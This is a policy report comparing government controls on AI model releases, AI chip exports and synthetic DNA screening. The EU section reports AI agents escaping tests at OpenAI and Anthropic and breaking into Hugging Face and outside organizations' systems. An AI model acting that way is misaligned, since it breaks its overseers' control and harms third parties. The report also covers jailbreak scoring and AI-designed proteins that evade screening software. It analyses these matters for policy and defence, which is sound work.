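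The government would reply that people can read source code, but they can't read the billions of numbers in a model's weights, which they download to run the model. This makes weights more like object code, whose status *Junger* left open. Even if weights are speech, *Junger* allows restrictions that prevent real harm, which would be easier to show for a model that can carry out cyberattacks than it was for a professor's encryption program.

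The free speech argument against a licence requirement is much stronger for a developer who wants to release weights to everyone than for a company like Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret. Requiring Anthropic to get a licence before sending its weights to a foreign data centre would interfere with a business transaction more than with publication. The 2025 rule avoided the conflict with free speech by exempting published weights, as export rules generally do for published information.

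Hosted access raises a separate question because customers usually receive readable text. Legion argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. That protection comes from a different law than the one Commerce relied on, and the suit ended before a judge considered the argument.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union set its rules in advance in a public statute, the AI Act. The Act covers general-purpose AI models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses *systemic risk* and applies stricter rules. Developers of such models don't need a licence to release them, but they have to assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

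Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission first used its new powers after AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible,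 said the requests also went to other developers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies could have a good defence, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far.

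The European process gives companies a much better idea of what officials can demand and how to contest it, but it is slow. The OpenAI incident happened in July, and by early December the Commission was still reading the replies to its questions. Commerce shut off Fable three days after its release. This comparison makes the American approach look slightly better than it should, because the hacking was over by the time the Commission had its powers and no model urgently needed to be switched off.

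### Private orders or published rules

Speed is the best reason to keep private orders. A new public rule usually takes months, and a model that helps criminals attack hospitals could do a lot of damage in that time. Secrecy can also be useful, because announcing the details of a jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on published tests without making them safer. Fixed rules also become outdated, as the 40-bit limit on encryption and the 2-metre limit on images of Israel did. Commerce could lift its order on Anthropic in 18 days because it didn't have to change a regulation.

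Kessler made a version of this argument to Congress, saying he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said that is-informed letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The Anthropic letter had no such review. Skipping it saved time but removed a chance for someone to ask why a concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence should block Canadians' access.

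One argument for published rules is that companies need to know in advance what could lead to a recall. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others for weeks before Fable's launch to test its safeguards, but the model was still recalled three days after release. No published rule specified which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify that. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A government could adopt a similar scale as its standard for intervening.

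Published rules also make it easier to detect favouritism. In February and March 2026, after a dispute over military use of its models, the administration labelled Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain and ordered agencies to stop using its products. In August a federal judge struck down the designation and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The ruling doesn't show that the export letter was also retaliation, and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest officials were worried about more than one company. But without a public standard, outsiders can't check whether the government treated Anthropic as it would have treated any other company.

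Anthropic does not oppose government control in principle. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by outside experts and for giving the government power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should write the rules. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants a standard way to evaluate models and remedies proportionate to the problem.

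The government can use both emergency orders and published rules. Commerce could keep the power to stop a release immediately, as long as the order expires after a few weeks unless officials give the company written reasons and a way to appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could then publish a temporary classification for models with certain abilities, using an existing category for new technologies. The satellite rules of 2020 put similar time limits on special conditions.

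The government would still have to keep the test questions and the details of an unfixed jailbreak secret, but it could publish the legal basis, the deadlines and the kinds of model covered without helping attackers much. Until it does, its influence over AI companies depends partly on their belief, which no court has confirmed, that it could lawfully send another letter like the one of 12 June.

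## Performance thresholds for supercomputers and AI chips

Commerce struggled to explain how letting a foreigner use Fable amounted to an export. The chips that run AI models are easier to treat as exports, because someone has to ship them. Commerce's chip rules rely largely on a performance threshold, above which chips need a licence that slower ones mostly don't. The United States first used such a rule for supercomputers, and had to raise the threshold almost a thousandfold in about eight years.

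### From codebreaking to the mass market

The first electronic digital computers, Colossus in Britain and ENIAC in the United States, came out of the Allied war effort. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) recounts how military and security programmes then paid for much of the early American research. Companies built most of the later machines, but weapons laboratories and codebreakers were among the main customers for the fastest ones.

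Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer needed American approval before it could go to a communist country. This became impractical once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and the Commerce Department released the first ones from control in January 1985. Officials then needed a line between a personal computer and a supercomputer. The United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, first agreed on a list of about ten machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

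Officials could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its hardware specifications, and the limit applied automatically to new models. Buyers in riskier countries also had to accept safeguards, which could include 24-hour surveillance of the machine and checks on its records.

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. The table shows the speed above which a computer needed an export licence for countries in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India. The first two limits predate the tiers. Some of the later changes took effect months after the dates shown.

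| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many were faster than the machines that a Chinese university had needed a licence to buy eight years earlier.

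### When a threshold can work

The government commissioned a study in 1995 to find a defensible performance threshold. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) began with three conditions for controlling computers at all. Some important military problems must require a very fast computer, hostile countries must have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that let officials keep track of them.

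These conditions mean that the threshold has to be higher than the speed of the fastest computer that officials can't control, or the rule will burden sellers without stopping buyers. It also has to be lower than the speed that the dangerous uses need.

To judge whether officials could control a computer, Goodman and colleagues considered its size, age and price, how many the maker had sold, whether dealers sold it and how easily the owner could expand it. A company can keep track of a dozen room-sized machines that its own engineers maintain, but not thousands of cabinets sold through dealers, especially if a customer can buy a small, legal version and add processors later. Manufacturers' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a popular model became uncontrollable about two years after launch, when a second-hand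 market had developed.

One group of military research programs in the study needed at least 7,000 MTOPS. In 1995 the fastest uncontrollable computers ran at about 4,200, so any threshold between 4,200 and 7,000 could keep those programs out of reach. The study expected this lower bound to rise to 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. At that point no threshold would work for these programs, because a limit of 7,000 would cover machines anyone could get from a dealer, and a limit of 7,600 would release computers fast enough to run the programs.

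Officials could then give up on the first group and protect a second one, which needed 10,000 MTOPS or more. But the study projected that uncontrollable computers would pass 16,000 MTOPS before 2000. It also found that the minimum speed for a given task tends to fall as programmers improve their methods, so the gap between the two bounds narrows from both sides. New military uses that need faster machines can reopen the gap, so the study recommended a review at least once a year.

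*Clusters*, groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one, were harder to fit into this scheme. The parts were sold openly, and the linking software was free. In 1995 the connections were slow, so clusters did well only on problems that split into nearly independent pieces. The study therefore based its lower bound on single machines with many processors. That choice became harder to justify as networks improved. By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies had all called for dropping MTOPS, partly because it measured single machines.

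### Raising the number on a forecast

The government based its 1996 limits largely on the Stanford study. GAO objected in its 1998 report *Export Controls* that the study lacked evidence that exports of the computers could not be controlled, and had not examined how hostile countries would use them. Computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters took over much of the work of checking buyers.

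Two of these checks failed badly. Russia got 16 IBM computers without the required licence and installed them at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems sold a computer that ended up at a Chinese military research institute, and the United States got it back that November. Congress responded to such concerns by requiring advance notice of sales and inspections after delivery. In *Export Controls*, GAO's testimony to the Senate, Johnson (2000) said that an inspection could show where a computer was but not what its owner used it for.

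At least at first, the limits were raised mainly because American companies' own mass-market products were making them obsolete, rather than because of foreign competition. GAO found in 1998 that countries such as China and Russia could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and American manufacturers reported no lost sales in those countries.

Sometimes the government raised the limit before those products existed. It justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would be selling servers of about that speed by early 2002. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The prediction came from the industry, and Commerce had not done its own study of foreign availability.

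The State Department replied that countries could link smaller computers anyway. But a few months earlier, a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single machine of the same nominal speed. In its report to Congress, the government did not resolve this disagreement and said little about the military uses of the computers that the new limit would release from control. In the Stanford study's terms, officials kept updating the lower bound and neglected the upper one. In February 2006 they replaced MTOPS with a formula measured in weighted teraflops, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found their justification incomplete.

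### How the rules measure an AI chip

The main measure for AI chips is *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Many AI chips can do twice as many operations when each number has half as many digits, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same score at either length. The calculation uses the chip's theoretical peak speed and excludes the higher figures that manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

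Nvidia's H100, probably the best-known AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824.

### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, American controls mostly restricted where chips went. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could rent them in another country and send its work over the internet. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals by controlling chips according to who will use them. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

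Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

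For H100s, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3, so the 759th chip crosses the threshold. The same calculation for other Nvidia chips gives:

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) and H200 (2024) | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

The rule adds up the computing power of *linked data centres*, which share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Norwegian company rents 500 H100s in Oslo to a customer from Beijing. That is 7.9 million TPP, so the new rule does not require a licence. The company then rents the customer another 500 in Bergen and connects the two sites to run as one. The total is now 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold.

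A *change of use* can also require a licence. If the Norwegian company had bought 1,000 H100s for European customers and later wanted to rent them all to the customer from Beijing, it would need permission even though no chip had moved. The rule applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. It also covers American chips built into a foreign-made server.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers based in the United States. It formally removes the unused control on model weights.

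This approach is easier to defend legally than the letter to Anthropic. The rule restricts the supply and transfer of the chips, so Commerce doesn't have to show that renting computing power is an export. However, Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of past rental arrangements could be challenged.

The rule counts a whole installation, so it also deals with the problem that clusters caused for MTOPS. A company can't avoid it by renting many slower chips in one place, as long as each chip is advanced enough for the rule to cover. The company could still rent from several unconnected data centres, although training one large model across them would be harder.

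### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Prosecutors have uncovered large-scale smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Successful smugglers leave few records, so the total number of smuggled chips is uncertain. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

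Renting was often legal, which made it easier to trace. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the B200's score, those chips total about 83 million TPP, or seven times the new threshold.

Just before the rule came out, a case arose involving Megaspeed, a data centre company that bought Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. These reports do not establish that Megaspeed diverted chips.

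The scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content. The House had passed its remote access bill in January, and the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule as long-awaited. However, Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal.

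The rule depends on where a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent are, which can be hard to establish. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes it as based in Singapore. A customer that wants to hide its headquarters or parent can use a chain of companies in other countries, so enforcement will rely heavily on identity checks by cloud firms.

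### Are chips still a chokepoint?

The case for chips as a chokepoint is that very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Three companies make nearly all the specialized memory. All these companies are in the United States or countries that cooperate with it on at least some controls. Training a leading model also takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so it is harder to hide than a few supercomputers were.

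China's own production weakens this argument, but how much depends on the quantity of its chips as well as their quality. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them had been its 910C model, with a TPP of roughly 12,000, they would have equalled about 150,000 H100s. That was a small fraction of Nvidia's output but comparable to the central estimate for smuggling. Controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to support Huawei, much as the encryption rules helped Brokat.

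Efficiency gains weaken the control even if China makes no more chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 8,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. A customer renting 758 H100s, just below the new threshold, could do the same amount of computing in about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments.

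Defenders of the controls can reply that efficiency also helps a company with ten times as many chips, which can use the same methods to train a better model, run more experiments and serve more customers. This is a good argument for controls meant to keep American companies ahead, but a much weaker one for controls meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from an opponent, because that ability takes less computing power every year, whoever is in the lead. The Stanford test was for the second aim, and no public document shows that 12,000,000 TPP is below what any specific dangerous use requires.

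The government has also pursued a third aim, selling chips. In January 2026 it began considering licences for H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of expecting to refuse them. Under the rule in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to American users, and buyers must screen their own remote customers. A Chinese company may therefore get a licence to import the same kind of chip that the November rule restricts it from renting abroad.

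### Faster computers, looser limits

Supercomputer thresholds stayed in force, but only because officials kept raising them. Most manufacturers obeyed them, although the machines at Sarov and in China show that distributors and buyers sometimes did not. Goodman and colleagues found few cases of hostile countries secretly getting Western supercomputers during the Cold War, so the controls probably denied those countries the best machines for decades. They judged that by 1995 the computing power needed for a basic nuclear weapon could no longer be controlled. The controls could still delay more demanding work, but officials published too little about the military uses to show by how much.

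For AI chips, the licence requirements are in force, but the smuggling cases show serious evasion by some sellers and intermediaries. Nobody can yet judge compliance with the remote access rule, since existing services have until February to get their licences. The controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China, though they have clearly not kept them out altogether. Scarcity matters more for AI than it did for weapons design, because one supercomputer could serve a weapons laboratory for years, while a company that wants to train and run the largest models needs a steady supply of new chips.

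## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The chip rule of November 2026 leaves cloud companies to find out who their customers really are. Companies that make DNA to order have checked their customers for more than twenty years, mostly without being legally required to. They can also check the product, because the requested sequence may show that an order is dangerous.

### A market that private firms built

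Governments once held much of the dangerous expertise in biology. The United States and the Soviet Union ran large biological weapons programmes during the Cold War, where scientists learned to grow, store and spread pathogens on a scale that nobody outside government attempted. But private firms developed the market for made-to-order DNA, which let researchers buy genes instead of extracting them from living organisms.

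DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, and its sequence is the order of those bases. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from a published sequence and commercially supplied DNA. Virologists weren't surprised, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a RAND history by Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026). But policymakers now had to consider that someone could obtain a virus without a sample of it.

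In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a piece of the smallpox genome using an invented company name and the address of a London house. The piece was 78 bases long, out of about 185,000, and scientists had helped the reporter design it to be as harmless as possible. Many suppliers did not screen orders for such short pieces, and some did not screen orders at all.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American company Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try out software that compared DNA orders with the genomes of pathogens the government regulated. A 2004 law then made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to make smallpox virus without permission. The law's definition of the virus arguably covered the much safer relative used in smallpox vaccine, so suppliers also feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices.

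### How a supplier checks an order

The details vary between companies, but a supplier that follows American guidance goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks who the customer is, compares the name with sanctions lists and looks for warning signs, such as an odd payment method or a stated use that doesn't fit the customer's job.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms. If part of the order matches a listed pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else, the software flags it. Such a stretch is a *sequence of concern*.
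3. A specialist looks at the flagged order and decides whether the match means anything.
4. If it does, the company asks what the DNA is for and looks for evidence that the customer does that kind of work, such as publications or references.
5. The company fills the order or refuses it. If it still has doubts, it contacts the FBI, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in its field offices.

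The supplier also keeps records. The 2010 guidance recommended keeping them for eight years because prosecutors have that long to bring charges for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

Most of the expense of screening comes from paying specialists to review flagged orders. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, so software flags many innocent orders. Suppose a company gets 5,000 orders a week and its software flags 1 percent of them. If a specialist needs 40 minutes for each, the 50 flagged orders take about 33 hours, nearly a full-time job. In most weeks, all 50 customers may be ordinary researchers. The price of DNA has fallen steeply but specialists' pay has not, so these reviews take up a growing share of what the company earns.

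In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing the specialists with an automatic comparison against a fixed list. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have caught less. They withdrew the proposal within months, after other companies and experts criticized it.

Checking shorter stretches of DNA catches more dangerous orders but also flags more innocent customers, much as a three-word phrase turns up in more books than a whole paragraph does. Screening can also miss an order split among several suppliers, because each supplier sees only what customers buy from it. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a central clearinghouse that would look for related orders at different companies. Suppliers have been reluctant to share such information because an order can reveal a customer's unpublished research.

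Newer software has reduced some of these costs. SecureDNA, a free system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares orders with its database in encrypted form, which keeps both the order and the list of dangerous sequences private. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers a free, open-source screening program.

### From advice to a condition of funding

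A federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government require common screening standards and tie research money to them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easier to update than a law and needed no new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services published it in 2010. It covered only double-stranded DNA, the form in which suppliers usually sell whole genes, and asked companies to detect sequences of concern as short as 200 bases inside longer orders, a threshold officials admitted was arbitrary.

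The department's 2023 guidance lowered the figure to 50 bases and added single-stranded DNA and RNA, a related molecule that carries the genes of many viruses. It also extended the definition of a sequence of concern to harmful genes from unregulated organisms, and added recommended duties for customers and for makers of DNA-printing machines. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a government summary, says that everyone involved should keep records when sequences of concern are transferred.

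In 2024, the White House made much of this advice a condition of research funding. Under its framework, scientists with federal life sciences grants could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a plan to screen 200-base stretches from 26 April 2025 and 50-base stretches from 13 October 2026, along with measures to detect split orders.

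The framework had no inspectors. Suppliers could choose their own screening software (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) and qualify by stating that they complied. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is three sentences long. Buyers could learn from it that the company promised to screen, but not how well the screening worked.

### Testing the checks

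In May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt, three researchers connected with MIT, reported that they had tested suppliers by trying to buy DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people and which American law strictly controls. They disguised the orders so that nothing they bought was identical to a regulated pathogen, but someone with laboratory skills could have used the material to reconstruct the virus's genetic sequence. Of the 38 companies they approached, 36 were willing to supply it. Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry body.

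The consortium called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The objection is reasonable, since a supplier that traces a doubtful order to a well-known laboratory will often be right to fill it. The test therefore doesn't show how many companies would have sold to a stranger, or how many recognized the DNA and trusted the buyer rather than recognizing nothing. But 36 out of 38 is still a poor result for a system that is supposed to stop and question orders like these. The researchers have since argued that the law should control such fragments as strictly as the virus.

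The second major test involved only software. In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study by researchers from Microsoft, the DNA suppliers IDT and Twist Bioscience, IBBIS and several other organizations. They used AI protein-design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins. Screening software works mainly by checking whether an order resembles a known threat, so the researchers tested whether it would detect altered proteins that might still do harm. Some of the programs missed many of them.

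The researchers told the software's developers about the weakness before publishing, and the developers fixed their programs. In a second test, the fixed software missed about 3 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. Epstein and colleagues treat the study as evidence of a weakness that it also helped to fix.

The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The 3 percent is also an average across programs, whose results differed. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up by members of the same team, tested four repaired programs on fragments as short as 50 bases. Two detected them reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

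Developers may have to keep making such repairs as design tools improve. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein does, regardless of what it resembles, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. In 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence whether it would help cause disease. Predicting this is still hard, but screening no longer has to depend entirely on lists.

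### The policy of November 2026

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage of the 2024 framework was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order also set a deadline for a plan to extend screening to research without federal money. Officials missed both deadlines. Epstein and colleagues say the order rescinded the framework, while the legal article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says it stayed in force until officials revised it.

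The replacement policy was released on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 bases or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

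NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and run surprise tests on suppliers and software. The tests are the most important change from 2024, because a supplier's own statement will no longer be enough. The screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Officials could then notice when one person places suspicious orders with several companies, as Church wanted, but only if the software flags at least some of those orders.

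*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*, quotes some specialists who welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for so much work in so little time. Esvelt said the policy would make misuse harder, but he was still concerned about people who split their purchases among suppliers and the many buyers the policy does not cover.

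### A grant condition or a law for every seller

Suppose two laboratories buy the same gene from a company that never screens. The first has a federal grant, so it has broken the terms of its funding. It could lose the grant immediately and be ineligible for further federal funding for up to five years, and the violation may count against its whole university. If it told the government it was complying, it could also face a fraud case under the False Claims Act. The second laboratory is funded only by private investors, so it has broken no screening rule. The seller hasn't broken one in either case, as long as it never claimed to be certified.

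A funding condition thus applies to the buyer and affects suppliers only because they want to keep their customers. That incentive is strong in this market. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded organizations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. A supplier that serves them may find it simplest to screen all its customers.

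Customers without federal funding pose a disproportionate risk, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a grant. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A company that sells only to private customers can skip screening and charge less than competitors that screen. The White House acknowledges this problem in the policy's preamble, according to NTI, but a rule about grants can't solve it.

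American suppliers already need permission to hold or transfer certain regulated sequences, and export licences to send some of them abroad. But these laws punish the sale of particular items and don't require suppliers to check their orders.

Congress could create a general duty to screen orders. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or DNA-printing machines in the United States to screen orders and verify customers. The House has a separate bill. Neither has passed, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress. A law would also be harder to reverse than the November policy, which a future president can replace as Trump replaced the 2024 framework.

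### Britain, the European Union and other markets

Britain published guidance in October 2024 that closely resembles the American guidance of 2023. It asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months, but suppliers face no penalty for ignoring it.

The European Commission's draft Biotech Act, from December 2025, would legally require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

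| | Who has to comply | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, for up to five years | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody; the guidance is for all suppliers and users | None | Published in 2024 |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA | Up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed |

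China and India have no national screening policy, but two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its screening rules. American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases, so foreign companies have a reason to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins think a US law covering the whole market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Unlike the old encryption rules, a screening rule that applies to anyone who sells in the United States gives foreign suppliers no advantage there.

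### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A *desktop synthesiser*, also called a benchtop synthesiser, makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Researchers like not having to wait for a delivery or show their sequences to another company. A mail-order supplier can check each sequence before making it, but a synthesiser's manufacturer may deal with the customer only at the sale. The buyer can then print thousands of sequences or resell the machine.

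Several people who commented on the 2022 draft guidance pointed out that manufacturers would have to track each machine throughout its life. The final guidance suggested that manufacturers do this and build screening into the machines. The 2024 framework would have required built-in screening from October 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024).

The November policy goes further by requiring new machines to print only what a verified screening service has authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This restores much of the control that a mail-order supplier has, provided the owner can't tamper with the machine.

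The policy doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many are in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. The policy also doesn't control sales in other countries. DNA Script, a French manufacturer, has appointed a distributor to sell its machines across India, according to SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India*. Its machines make single-stranded DNA, so a user needs to do more work to produce a working gene, and much more to produce a virus.

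### Should screening be compulsory?

The industry's case for voluntary screening was strongest in 2010. Scientists could not agree on which sequences were dangerous, and the smallpox law had shown the problems that could arise when Congress tried to define one. Companies could change their methods as the science changed, and they had good reason to be careful because an attack with purchased DNA would be disastrous for their business. The voluntary system also seemed to work, as a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organization, found that suppliers widely followed the guidance.

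Some scientists consider even voluntary screening mostly symbolic. They argue that universities and funders already supervise laboratories, and that making a pathogen takes practical skills as well as DNA. Epstein and colleagues respond that the number of people with those skills is likely to grow, and that AI models may make pathogens even easier to produce.

Voluntary screening fails mainly because a malicious customer can choose the supplier. Even if 95 percent of companies screen well, a determined buyer can look for one that doesn't, while the careful companies pay for checks that this buyer avoids. That is why Twist and another American biotechnology company, Ginkgo, have supported bills to make screening compulsory, which is unusual for an industry facing regulation. In June 2026, researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials also called for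 mandatory screening and recordkeeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Larger companies may have another motive, since they can absorb the costs more easily than small competitors, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that incumbents could benefit as a result. Free software and clear public standards would reduce this risk, but neither was available in 2010. With both in place, the remaining arguments for voluntary screening are fairly weak.

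Even with a law, some companies might screen poorly. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes two goals for 2030 set by Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because some gaps would remain, Sentinel also wants governments and companies to avoid revealing which suppliers are weakest. NIST will face the same problem when deciding how much to publish about its surprise tests.

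### What the checks can stop

The first test applies here to rules that began within the industry. Companies have screened orders voluntarily for two decades, and their checks have become stricter. The American government has made these checks a condition of funding, but it has only just started to apply the new version and has not required every seller to carry them out.

Large suppliers do well on the second test. Mehta and Hopkins report that most of them screened orders by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent. Interviews with 18 companies, published the same year, showed that methods and sensitivity varied even among those that screened. Nearly all this evidence is self-reported by companies. NIST's tests should produce better evidence if the agency gets the money to run them.

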